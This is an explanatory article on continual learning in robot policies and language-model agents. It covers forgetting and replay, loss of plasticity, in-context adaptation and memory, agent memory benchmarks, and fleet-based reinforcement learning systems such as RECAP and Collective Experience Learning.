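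To remedy this, they recorded eight varied movements before any of the tasks, covering the reaches and wrist turns they expected the robot to need, and fixed the range from those. The reordered averages rose to 94.4 and 92.7. Choosing the movements requires some foresight, because making the range two and a half times wider lowered the score by about 24 points.

### Why simulated robots seemed to forget less

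Zhu and colleagues present their findings as a correction to two studies from March 2026. One of these, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), reports resistance with replay, so it conflicts with their findings less than its title suggests. Liu, Kim and colleagues trained two large models, π0 and GR00T N1.5, on sequences of simulated tasks from LIBERO, a standard collection. With about 20% of the old data stored, the average loss of success on old tasks was close to zero for both models, while small networks without pretraining lost 13 to 25 percentage points. With 2% stored, the large models lost 10 to 20 points and the small ones 40 to 50. Without replay, the large models lost between 56 and 76 points, which is not far from what happened on the physical arms.

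Liu and colleagues also found that much of the lost skill was still present in some form. When they retrained π0 on an old task, it regained its best performance in 6% to 11% of the original training time, whereas a small network often took longer than it had the first time. That would be useful to an engineer who still has the old demonstrations, but until the robot was retrained, its owner would have a robot that could no longer do a task such as folding towels.

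Hu and colleagues pose a more serious challenge, because their simulated robots kept their skills without replay. On three sets of LIBERO tasks, performance on old skills fell by one percentage point or less, and in one set it improved. They combined a large pretrained model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and on-policy reinforcement learning. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix *W*<sub>0</sub> and trains two thin matrices *B* and *A*, so that the network uses *W*<sub>0</sub> + *BA*. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the robot tries the task itself, and training makes its more successful actions more likely.

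All three parts were necessary. On one set of tasks, the full recipe ended with 81% average success. This fell to 30% when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with imitation of demonstrations, to 13% with a small network, and to 7% when training could change all the weights instead of using LoRA. They offer a reason for each drop. Imitation raises the probability of the demonstrated action even if the policy almost never chooses it, which can require a large change to the policy, while reinforcement learning only shifts probability among actions the policy already takes. A large network has so many weights that the gradients for two tasks seldom point along the same directions. LoRA stops a few layers from changing drastically.

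Zhu and colleagues trained their model by imitation and changed all its weights. It forgot badly, as Hu and colleagues' tests suggest a model trained that way would. The two papers are therefore compatible, and their results may differ more because of the training method than because of simulation.

Zhu and colleagues give three reasons why simulated tests might make models look better than they are. One is that LIBERO tasks share the same arm and similar surroundings, so learning one task can interfere less with the others. Results from Liu and colleagues give this some support, because they saw more damage to the visual part of the network when the backgrounds differed more. But drastic forgetting can happen in simulation too. After He and colleagues trained a model on ten LIBERO tasks in turn without replay, it succeeded in 78% of trials on the last task and in none on the other nine.

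Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the models' retention is not just old knowledge of similar tasks from pretraining, at least when the store is large. They tested a version of π0 that had learned from images and text but not from robot recordings. It forgot almost as little as the normal version and succeeded slightly more often overall. Robot pretraining did help when the store was tiny.

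The third and strongest objection is that the simulated studies set the range of movement using data from all the tasks, including ones the robot had not yet reached. A robot in a home can't do this, and the drop from 97.2 to 45.7 shows how much the range can matter. But eight calibration recordings recovered most of the loss, so seeing future tasks probably gives little advantage when the designer can predict how the robot will need to move.

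Other tests on physical robot arms support the main finding. In the five-task experiment by Zhao and colleagues, plain sequential training ended with 16% success and replay with 78%. Replay did worse for Chen and colleagues, who stored only 100 single images per task rather than whole recordings. They raised the final average from 60% to 92% by also training the network to respond to old instructions as its previous version would have. For a robot that learns a few dozen chores, forgetting now looks manageable if someone keeps the old data and tests the old skills. Without those tests, an owner might not know what the robot had forgotten, which could include stopping when a child comes near.

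### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains for long enough can also lose the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In a well-known 2024 paper in Nature, Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and others showed this in experiments based on images of handwritten digits. Networks got worse at learning after long training on changing data, and small networks declined sooner. This problem differs from forgetting because replaying old examples doesn't restore a network's ability to learn new ones.

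*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), which shares an author with the 2024 work, reports the same effect in language models. The researchers trained models on eight languages in rotation. After each rotation they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its errors fell. Models with 5 and 12 million weights were already learning Vietnamese more slowly after the second rotation than after the first. One with 83 million began to decline only after the seventh, and the largest, with 314 million, eventually declined too. Larger models can train for longer before the decline begins, but doubling a model's size less than doubles the amount of training it can take.

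Part of the cause may be that weights grow during training, so a step of a given size makes less difference. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the learning rate again can restore much of the lost ability to learn. But when Zhao and colleagues restarted the learning rate for each new task in a robot simulation, forgetting rose from 15 to 27 points, while the score for learning new long tasks rose from 49 to 65.

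Loss of plasticity is probably not what currently keeps robots from learning. π0.5 is several times larger than any of the language models in the test, and Zhu and colleagues saw no sign of the problem over ten tasks. Most experiments also switch abruptly between tasks, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds the effect weaker when conditions change gradually, as they do when a gripper wears down. Loss of plasticity could matter more for a robot that trained every night for years.

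### Feedback, breakages and computing power

The most promising method for reducing forgetting relies on reinforcement learning, which needs a signal of success. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the simulator gave a reward of 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if not. Zhu and colleagues needed people to provide demonstrations and to judge which stages the robot had completed. A home provides little feedback, and that feedback is often ambiguous. An owner who refolds a towel may be correcting the robot or may just want the towel to fit on a different shelf.

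A robot could use its cameras to judge its own work, but errors in judgment matter most for the skills it has yet to learn. Suppose it succeeds at a new task 10% of the time and misjudges 10% of both its successes and its failures. In 100 attempts, it correctly marks 9 of its 10 successes and wrongly marks 9 of its 90 failures as successes, so half of the attempts it learns to repeat are failures. Random errors like these mostly slow learning. A consistent error is worse, because training would reinforce it. If the cameras can't detect cracks, the robot could learn a way of stacking plates that cracks them.

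Even a perfectly accurate success signal contains little information, because it gives a single yes or no for the whole attempt, whereas a demonstration gives the right movement at every moment. Hu and colleagues used about 50,000 attempts to train one of their models. If each took a minute, a single robot would need nearly five weeks without a break, and someone would have to put the objects back each time.

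Many of those attempts fail. In one of their tests, the model started with a 57% success rate. Unlike in a simulator, a glass dropped in a real kitchen stays broken and leaves splinters on the floor. Trial and error also requires the robot to vary what it does. Hu and colleagues got enough variety from π0 by adding random noise to the process that generates its movements. A physical arm would carry out those variations at full strength, near breakable objects and possibly people. Learning from demonstrations avoids most of this danger, but a person has to steer the robot through the task, often hundreds of times.

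Training also takes much more computing power than running a finished policy. To act, the robot needs only the weights. To train all of them with the usual algorithm, a computer must also hold a gradient and two running averages for each weight, along with the intermediate results for every example in the batch. Zhu and colleagues used eight data-centre processors with 96 gigabytes of memory each. They may have chosen eight for speed, so fewer might be enough, but eight is far more than a household robot is likely to carry. LoRA reduces the load considerably. Hu and colleagues used it to train about 100 million weights in a model with 7 billion, although each example still had to pass through the whole model.

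Storage is less of a problem. Zhu and colleagues' 4,000 demonstrations take up 35 gigabytes, so the 100 recordings in their replay store would need about one gigabyte. A robot can easily store that much, or send it to a data centre where its maker can train on recordings from many robots.

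## Adapting without changing the weights

A robot whose gripper has started to slip may not need new weights if its context includes the last few seconds of movement. This works only if the developer varied the grip during training, so that the network learned what slipping looks like and how to respond.

### Estimating the ground from half a second of walking

In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), a well-known demonstration, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used two networks to make a 12-kilogram four-legged robot walk without cameras. A base policy moves the legs, and an adaptation module estimates how the terrain and load are affecting them. Neither network's weights change while the robot walks.

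Both phases of training take place in simulation. In the first, reinforcement learning trains the base policy using information that a physical robot wouldn't have: the friction, the height of the ground, the mass and position of the load, and the strength of each of the 12 motors. An encoder μ compresses these 17 numbers, *e*, into eight numbers, *z*, which the policy π uses to choose its next action:

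*z*<sub>*t*</sub> = μ(*e*<sub>*t*</sub>)

*a*<sub>*t*</sub> = π(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *z*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *x* is the robot's state (its joint positions and speeds, its tilt, and which feet touch the ground), and *a* is a set of target positions for the joints. Training adjusts μ and π together, so *z* comes to represent the aspects of the surroundings that matter for walking.

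The second phase trains the adaptation module φ to estimate *z* without access to *e*. Its input is the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

*ẑ*<sub>*t*</sub> = φ(*x*<sub>*t*−50:*t*−1</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*−50:*t*−1</sub>)

This is possible because the same command moves a leg differently on ice than on gravel. The simulator can supply the true *z*, so the module is trained to reduce the squared difference between *ẑ* and *z*. Kumar and colleagues let the simulated robot walk using the module's own estimates, which were random at first, and paired the resulting stumbles with the correct values. This trains the network on the situations its own mistakes create, like the corrective training that Ross, Bagnell and Gordon proposed in 2011. The two phases took about 27 hours on a desktop computer.

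On the physical robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second and the policy issues commands a hundred times a second. To make the robot slip, the researchers poured oil on a plastic sheet and wrapped the robot's feet in plastic. In the trial they analysed, the feet began to slide after about two seconds and the gait faltered. The recent history then included commands that had produced unexpected movements, so *ẑ* changed and the fixed policy gave different commands. The stride returned to roughly its old rhythm, with slightly more torque at the knee, and *ẑ* kept its new values while the floor remained slippery. The robot crossed the oil in 90% of runs.

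In simulated tests where the conditions kept changing, the full system succeeded 73.5% of the time, close to the 76.2% of a policy that was given the true *z*. Without the module, success fell to 52.1%. A policy trained to walk the same cautious way in all conditions reached 62.4%. The worst method, at 41.7%, searched for a good *z* by collecting trial walks in the new conditions, which had often changed again before it finished. When conditions change this quickly, a fixed network that has already learned how to adapt can beat a system that starts learning only when it meets the new conditions.

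SkildAI's controller for damaged robots is a more recent example of this approach. *PhysMem* (2026) extends it from movement to planning. A frozen vision-language model learns about the physical properties of unfamiliar objects by interacting with them, and the system checks each lesson before storing it in memory.

### Memory in a vision-language-action model

A robot that keeps half a second of history can detect a slip, but it can't remember which plates are clean. Many VLAs use only the current images because a longer history takes too much time to process. Four cameras that each supply one image a second produce 3,600 images in fifteen minutes, and the robot would have to process them in the fraction of a second it has to choose its next movement.

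*MEM* (Multi-Scale Embodied Memory; Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of memory that Physical Intelligence added to its π0.6 model in March 2026. The short-term memory holds recent camera images and joint positions. It covers six moments, one second apart, in general training, and up to 18 moments over 54 seconds after further training for particular tasks. An encoder divides each image into patches and, in every fourth layer, combines each patch with the same patch from earlier images. It then passes on only the current patches, which now contain information about the recent past, so the rest of the network receives no more image data than it would without memory.

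The long-term memory is a short text summary, *m*. One part of the model reads the summary, the goal *g* and the current observation *o*, then outputs the next subtask *l* (such as "pick up the bowl") and an updated summary. Another part turns the subtask and the recent observations into a short sequence of movements, *a*:

π<sub>high</sub>(*l*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, *m*<sub>*t*+1</sub> | *o*<sub>*t*</sub>, *m*<sub>*t*</sub>, *g*)

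π<sub>low</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*:*t*+*H*</sub> | *o*<sub>*t*−*K*:*t*</sub>, *l*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, *g*)

The model takes its notes, *m*, as input at the next step. To train it to write them, the researchers had a language model summarise recordings and leave out details the robot no longer needed. For example, after the robot puts away a green, a blue and a yellow bowl, the summary need only mention three bowls.

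Without memory, π0.6 had to guess which of four drawers a person had hidden an object in, and was right 25% of the time. It was right 50% of the time about whether the coffee grinder needed another scoop. With MEM, it could reliably remember where objects were. In longer tests, robots fetched ingredients in unfamiliar kitchens and cleaned up a kitchen, with ten trials for each recipe or task. Both kinds of memory were essential. Without the recent images, the robot could get stuck wiping the same surface. It needed the summary to keep track of earlier steps, such as opening a cabinet it still had to close.

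MEM can also stop a robot from repeating a failure, which a fixed policy tends to do if its context doesn't change. The researchers tested this with a chopstick on an unusually low table and a refrigerator whose appearance didn't show which side opened. They trained the model on failed attempts, each followed by a person's demonstration of a better one, and kept the failure in its short-term memory. After a failure, the trained policy lowered its grasp or tried the other side of the door. A policy without memory, trained on the same corrections, did much worse because it had no record of what it had already tried.

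Memory can also make a robot perform worse. A policy that sees its own past actions may learn to copy them instead of looking at the scene. MEM avoided this problem and performed as well as π0.6 on tasks that needed no memory. Torne and colleagues attribute this to their varied training data. A version given memory only in the last stage of training used it noticeably less well.

"Long-term" here means up to fifteen minutes, within a single task. Physical Intelligence says that a robot managing chores over days or weeks would need memory at several further time scales. The summary tends to leave out failed attempts. When the researchers listed every past instruction instead, performance fell significantly, because a robot that had tried three times to pick up a bowl had a list unlike anything in its mostly flawless training demonstrations. But leaving out failures means that a robot that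 works out how to grasp a chopstick after several failed attempts probably has no record of the lesson hours later.

### Notes, retrieval and skill files

Language-model agents can keep much longer records because text is compact. The simplest method is to leave the entire history in the context. When the history grows too long, the agent can maintain a notepad, which the software inserts into the context at every step. Retrieval systems store many short memories and insert only those that seem most relevant to the current task. A skill file contains instructions or code for one type of job, and the agent loads it when such a job comes up. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), for example, agents work through 100 tasks in a row and can write or revise skill files after feedback on each task.

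These methods can improve an agent's performance. An early agent, *CLIN* (2023), wrote notes as it attempted simulated science experiments. On repeated attempts it outperformed Reflexion, an agent that reflects on its own failures, by 23 percentage points. Notes from earlier tasks also raised its performance on the first try at a new task by 13 points. In *SCLATE* (2026), which ran ten models through 346 rounds of work, every memory setup beat having no memory. But adding a specialised memory system to an agent's built-in notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

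*MemDev-Bench* (2026) covers 68 programming tasks that a coding agent had failed in three separate attempts without memory. The agent's changes fixed 18.1% of the previously failing software tests without memory, and between 23.2% and 28.6% with each of 18 memory setups. Choosing only tasks the agent had failed without memory probably exaggerates the improvement somewhat. Memory rarely helped the agent find more of the right files, but it did help the agent decide what to change inside them.

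A correct skill can still do harm if the agent applies it to the wrong task. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair code in several recurring families of tasks. The system tested each proposed skill before storing it. Limiting skills to the family they came from raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In a wider test, this design beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055 and one with a single shared memory by 0.063, so the shared memory did slightly worse than no updates at all.

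### Do agents improve over a sequence of tasks?

A high score doesn't show that an agent has learned anything, because a strong model may do well from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice on the same sequence. In one run it kept its history, and in the other it started every task afresh. The gain is the difference in average reward between the two runs. To compare different kinds of work, they divided it by the greatest improvement possible:

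*ĝ* = (*r̄*<sub>history</sub> − *r̄*<sub>fresh</sub>) / (*r*<sub>max</sub> − *r̄*<sub>fresh</sub>)

If an agent scores 0.40 out of 1 when it starts afresh and 0.55 with its history, it has gained 0.15 of the 0.60 it could have gained, or 25%.

The benchmark covers six kinds of work, from forecasting disease outbreaks to playing poker. The tasks within each kind share a structure that general knowledge doesn't reveal. One sequence has 40 questions about an unfamiliar database in which, for instance, electronics prices are in cents but other prices are in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more for using fewer. Halfway through, the database's structure changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

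These are the average gains, as a percentage of the greatest possible improvement:

| Model | Whole history in context | Notepad | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 | Claude Code: 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 | Mem0: 20.2; Codex: 14.6; ACE: 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 | – |

Mem0 is a retrieval system, ACE maintains a playbook of lessons, and Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that condense their history as it grows. The measured gains don't fully support Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain context beats dedicated memory. Mem0 matched plain context with GPT-5.4, the notepad did slightly better than plain context with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the margins of error are several points wide. But paying more for a memory system didn't guarantee more learning. A full run with ACE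 cost $62.80, compared with $18.40 for GPT-5.4 with its whole history.

Results varied widely between tasks. Claude Code achieved 65% of the possible improvement in sales prediction and 44% on the database task. The best system overall, Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history, barely improved at poker, at working in a codebase, or at drawing conclusions from medical studies. Agents often kept an early mistaken belief even after feedback that their answers were wrong. They also overreacted to the latest task or failed to reuse what they had already found out.

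The best result is about a quarter of the possible improvement, but nobody knows how much more an ideal learner could achieve in a few dozen tasks. The models also date from April 2026 or earlier. The results do show that a system can keep records without learning from them.

In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) examined whether the choice of tasks affects such results. They compared ordinary sequences of coding, research and language reasoning tasks with sequences designed so that solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks would be useful later. The designed sequences separated good memory designs from poor ones much more clearly. On ordinary sequences and on separate test tasks, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made agents worse. A listing of their results gives 66.7% accuracy on a designed coding sequence and 44.5% on an ordinary one, but these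 are scores rather than gains, so they don't show how much memory contributed.

People's jobs probably fall between these two kinds of sequence. A bookkeeper who closes the same company's accounts every month can reuse much of what they learned in earlier months, while an emergency repair worker may need a particular lesson only once a year and have to recognise when it applies.

### Where context stops being enough

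A fixed model adapts best to changes that resemble those in its training. Kumar and colleagues varied the simulated load from 0 to 6 kilograms, yet the physical robot could carry 12. It also got down outdoor steps in 70% of trials without having encountered stairs before. The policy can therefore handle some conditions outside its training, but not all. Training varied motor strength by only 10% in either direction, so there is little reason to expect this policy to cope with a dead motor. The module also passes only eight numbers to the policy, whatever happens to the robot.

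Context is also finite, and compressing it means deciding in advance what will matter. If a robot's summary leaves out the colour of a bowl, the robot can't use that summary to find the bowl when its owner asks for the green one. As notes accumulate, the system moves further from the conditions in which its developer tested it.

Motor skill is especially hard to store as text. The right force for gripping a wet plate depends on the plate's weight, how wet it is and how it starts to slide. Code can hold more of a skill than prose, at least when the skill has reusable parts. *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026) compares memories that contain runnable code with ones that contain only prose. Average performance was similar, but the memories with code had an advantage on later characters that combined several components. The agent also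 drew well when the researchers supplied an explicit breakdown of each character, but the memories it wrote from experience never became as useful.

Learning a skill in context may still be possible despite these limits, because a network's input can include more than words. MEM's short-term memory contains images and joint positions, so it can preserve details that would be lost in a sentence, such as the angle of a failed grasp. The hard part is keeping such detailed records for months and finding the right one in a fraction of a second.

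### Context as a learning rule

A network that receives its history as input can apply what Abel and colleagues call a learning rule internally, without changing its weights. The objection that a fixed model "cannot learn" therefore holds only if learning has to happen in the weights.

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues gave a simple mathematical example in 2023. Suppose the context contains pairs of inputs *x*<sub>*i*</sub> and answers *y*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the task is to predict the answer for a new input *x*. A linear model that starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size *η*, predicts

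*ŷ* = *η* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *y*<sub>*i*</sub> (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> · *x*)

After a small model updates its weights on stored examples, its prediction for a new input can be a sum of the stored answers, each weighted by how closely its input matches the new one. The simplest version of attention, the operation a language model uses to compare its current input with earlier ones, computes the same kind of sum. A network with fixed weights can therefore make the same prediction as the updated model.

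In principle, a large enough fixed network with a long enough context could learn anything that a weight-changing system could. But the learning rule inside the network is itself a product of training, so it can be much narrower than gradient descent, which works on almost any data. The rule inside RMA, for example, adapts a robot's walk to different ground and would be useless for folding a towel. Large language models have a much more general rule, as their success in programming suggests, but the small gains on Continual Learning Bench suggest that it's still unreliable over long sequences.

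Researchers could settle the question by giving two versions of the same model the same long series of jobs, with equal feedback and computing power. One version would have only context and memory, while the other could also change its weights. Continual Learning Bench has not yet tested weight updates, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) freezes the weights by design. The series should last for months and include work unlike the model's training, since memory is more likely to be enough when the model already has the necessary skills. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* suggests useful criteria, such as whether a system can replace outdated beliefs, combine new facts with old knowledge, and recall a fact that is only indirectly relevant. If the version without weight updates kept pace on such work, Amodei would be right that context gets a model most of the way. If it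 levelled off while the other kept improving, that would support Patel.

For robots, the jobs would have to include physical skills that improve with practice, such as inserting a plug quickly. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) tests whether agents can use experience from simple household tasks in longer ones, but it compares learning in context with learning written skills, not with changing the weights. Physical Intelligence has pursued both learning in context and changing the weights. Sixteen days after announcing MEM, it published a method that speeds up precise tasks by training on a few hours of the robot's own practice.

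## Retraining robots from the experience of a fleet

In fleet retraining, a developer pools the recordings of many robots, trains one shared policy on them in a data centre, and sends the new weights back to every robot. The robots don't need the computing power for training. If one robot keeps dropping a glass teapot, the others can learn from its failures before they handle one. A hundred robots could make the 50,000 attempts in Hu and colleagues' simulation in a little over eight hours, while one robot would need nearly five weeks.

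### The loop and the people in it

Robots attempt a task, someone judges each attempt, the recordings go into a shared store, a training algorithm adjusts the weights, and the robots load the new version and carry on. Once engineers have set up the storage, training and loading, those steps can run without people, but the attempts and the judging still take a lot of human work.

People also have to teach the robots before the loop can start, because a policy that always fails gives the algorithm no successes to learn from. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) began with about 650 hours of recordings for eight tasks. About 337 hours were human demonstrations, and in another 188 hours operators deliberately explored ways the tasks could go wrong.

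While the robots work, staff watch for danger and put objects back where they were. In some systems they also take the controls when a robot is about to make a mistake. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a day when 96 robots packed phones into boxes from 10:37 to 18:30, stopping for an hour while the operators had lunch. The fleet made 9,834 attempts, so somebody had to judge an attempt and reset a table every two and a half seconds on average. On average, at least one robot developed a fault every 22 minutes, but the fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time to these faults because the other robots kept going.

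A recording of one phone-packing attempt is about 1.6 gigabytes. The robot sends it to the data centre only after an operator has marked it as a success or a failure, because the algorithm treats the two differently. The robots don't wait for one another. Yu and colleagues estimate that if each update had waited for an attempt from every robot, the fleet would have made only a third as many attempts.

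Three recent systems use this loop in different ways:

| | RECAP | Learning While Deploying | Collective Experience Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2025 | spring 2026 | October 2026 |
| Robots | four in one laundry test | 16 | up to 96 |
| Policy | one for each task | one for eight tasks | one for each task |
| Human corrections during the loop | optional | yes | none |
| New weights | after hundreds of attempts | every 50 training steps | every 500 training steps |

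### Marking good and bad movements

A robot that learns by imitation will learn mistakes if it copies failed attempts, but discarding those attempts wastes hours of robot time. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method developed at Physical Intelligence that keeps the failures and marks which movements helped.

A separate network, the value function *V*, looks at the camera images and predicts how the attempt will go. The reward is −1 for every time step, 0 at a successful end, and a large negative number at a failed one. In an attempt that is going well, *V* is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left. The advantage of what the robot did over the next *N* steps is

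*A*<sub>*t*</sub> = *r*<sub>*t*</sub> + … + *r*<sub>*t*+*N*−1</sub> + *V*(*o*<sub>*t*+*N*</sub>) − *V*(*o*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where *r* is the reward and *o* is what the robot observes. Suppose that *V* predicts 100 more steps to fold a shirt and, ten steps later, predicts 80. The robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in 10, so the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10. If it had dropped a sleeve and the prediction had risen to 120, the advantage would have been −30.

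During training, the software adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input if the advantage is above a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" if it isn't. The policy learns to produce the movements that go with each label. After deployment, the software always includes the positive label in the input, which selects the better movements.

Human corrections are always labeled positive, on the assumption that an expert knows best. Amin and colleagues are cautious about how much a robot can learn from these corrections, because taking over from a moving robot is disruptive and operators vary in how well they do it. Corrections help the robot with large mistakes but do little to make it faster.

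RECAP more than doubled throughput, the number of successes per hour, at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Throughput rises when the robot works faster as well as when it fails less often. The success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours.

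The method can also remove a particular fault. The researchers laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the policy to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without any corrections, the policy folded the shirt properly 97% of the time. On box assembly, throughput fell after the first round of training but was double its starting level after the second.

In every round, Amin and colleagues went back to the original pretrained weights and trained them on all the recordings collected so far for the task. They found that this avoided drift, which can build up if each round starts from the weights of the last. The method is sensible, but it produces a model specialized for one task and leaves open how a single robot would keep dozens of skills.

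### Updating the policy while the robots work

Learning While Deploying, from a team led by the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, trained one policy for all its tasks and updated it during the working day. Four of the 16 two-armed robots restocked groceries, and the other 12 were split evenly among brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes. In one eight-hour run, it typically took 41 seconds for data from a finished attempt to reach the training computers and 38 seconds for new weights to reach a robot.

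Brewing tea takes several minutes, and the robot receives a reward of 1 only at the end, if it succeeded. To work out which earlier movements helped, the system trains a critic, a network that estimates how likely a movement is to lead to success. The recordings come from experts, older policies and people exploring failures, so averaging their rewards can be misleading. For example, if a robot fails to lift a teapot in eight recordings with a poor grip and succeeds in two with a better one, the average reward is 0.2, even though the better grip worked both times.

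Wang and colleagues therefore have a network predict the whole spread of the critic's estimates for the movements recorded in a given situation. Training then aims at a point high in that spread, the quantile *τ*:

*τ* = *τ*<sub>base</sub> − 0.3*H*

*H* ranges from 0, when the network's value estimate is certain, to 1, when it is completely uncertain. During live training *τ*<sub>base</sub> was 0.9, so the system targeted a value near the top of the spread when uncertainty was low and a lower value when it was high. The software also keeps *τ* within fixed limits. The policy then shifts its movements in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

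Two measures protect the robots' existing skills. About half of every training batch consists of old recordings, which is a form of experience replay. Live training changes only the part of the network that generates movements, while the larger part that interprets images and instructions stays frozen.

After four hours of live training, which produced about 60 robot-hours of recordings, the policy reached an average score of 95%. This average combines two measures. For the grocery tasks, the score is the success rate, which averaged almost 99%. For the four long tasks, it is the average score per step, with half marks for a step that took a second try, and that averaged 91%. If a robot completes 91% of its steps and the steps are independent, it finishes a six-step task only 57% of the time. The tea task scored 89%, but the share of perfect cups was probably different, and may have been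 higher or lower than 57%.

Live training also accounts for less than half of the overall improvement. A policy that only imitated demonstrations averaged 76%. Reinforcement learning on the stored recordings, before any robot went to work, raised that to 88%, and live training added another seven points. Live training mattered more on the long tasks, where the stored recordings raised the average from 68% to 79% and live training then raised it to 91%.

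### Using failures to choose what to practise

Collective Experience Learning needs no human corrections once the loop is running. The robots learn by imitating their own successful attempts, and their failures determine which parts of those attempts they train on most.

Suppose a robot is closing a phone box and the lid topples over. An operator marks the attempt as a failure. The software takes up to three seconds of the recording, stopping a third of a second before the end because the operator may have reacted late. It converts each frame into a list of numbers, *z*, that describes the camera images and the positions of the joints. Then it goes through the successful attempts in the shared store, which may come from any robot, and looks in each for the stretch that best matches the failure. The mismatch is

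*c* = min<sub>*p*</sub> (1/*M*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ‖*z*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>fail</sup> − *z*<sub>*p*(*i*)</sub><sup>success</sup>‖

Here *M* is the number of frames in the failed clip, and *p*(*i*) is the successful frame that the software pairs with failed frame *i*. Each time *i* increases by one, *p*(*i*) must increase by one or two. This keeps events in order but allows for the two robots having moved at different speeds.

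The software keeps the ten successful attempts with the smallest mismatch and extends each matching stretch by a second at both ends, so that it includes what the successful robot did next. Every one-second movement in the store has a training weight *w* (unrelated to the weights of the network), which the software then updates:

*w* ← 0.88*w* + overlap

The overlap is the share of the movement inside a matching stretch. Training draws movements in proportion to *w* and teaches the policy to imitate them. The policy never imitates a failed movement. If lids keep toppling across the fleet, a growing share of training uses movements in which the lid stayed on. Once lids stop toppling, newer failures outweigh the toppled lids.

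Yu and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why this should help. A task has several stages, and stage *k* fails with probability *φ*<sub>*k*</sub>, so the chance of finishing the task is the product of the (1 − *φ*<sub>*k*</sub>) terms. Each successful attempt contains every stage once, so drawing evenly from successes gives easy and hard stages the same amount of practice. But the benefit of a little practice on stage *k* is proportional to *φ*<sub>*k*</sub>², so it helps 16 times as much on a stage that fails 20% of the time as on one that fails 5% of the time. The proof assumes that practising one stage doesn't affect the others and that the search tends to find the stages that fail most.

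An experiment with 16 robots suggests that the search does find them. The robots initially packed phones successfully 79.2% of the time. Training with the search raised this to 86.7%. Training that drew evenly from the successes lowered it to 64.2%, so a robot that simply copies its own successes can evidently get worse at its job.

These are the success rates on all five tasks, each with the largest fleet that the researchers tried:

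| Task | Robots | After demonstrations | After human corrections | After fleet learning | People steering the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding T-shirts | 16 | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

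Each figure comes from 120 trials. For the policies, the researchers split the trials between two robots that had contributed no training data, which shows that the improvement carries over to other robots of the same model. Human teaching accounted for most of the gain, raising the average from 36% to 81% before fleet learning raised it to 97%. But the last failures are often the hardest to remove, and fleet learning removed 86% of those that remained after human teaching.

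The robots' lead over people is less impressive than it looks, because the people had to steer a robot by remote control, which is awkward. On phone packing, one of the six operators succeeded in 5 of 20 trials and two succeeded in 19 each. The paper's comparisons with other methods are also uneven. RECAP scored 75% on phone packing, but Yu and colleagues used an adapted version and ran it for a single round on about 1,400 recordings. Their own method learned from nearly 10,000 attempts.

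On phone packing, the success rate after training rose with the size of the fleet, from 51% with 4 robots to 71% with 8, 87% with 16, 93% with 32 and 98% with 96. The two smallest fleets ended up below the 79% they had started from. Every robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also produced more recordings, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more robots from the effect of more data.

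### Practising one stage of a skill

A robot doesn't always need a fleet to improve. It may be able to pick up a screwdriver and carry it to the screw, but fail in the last millimetre. In *RL Token*, a method that Physical Intelligence published shortly after MEM, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) let a single robot practise just that part.

The researchers adapt the company's π0.6 model to the task with a few demonstrations and then freeze it. A small added network compresses the model's internal representation of the scene into a short list of numbers, the RL token. To keep the important information in the token, they train this network together with another that must reconstruct the original representation from the token alone.

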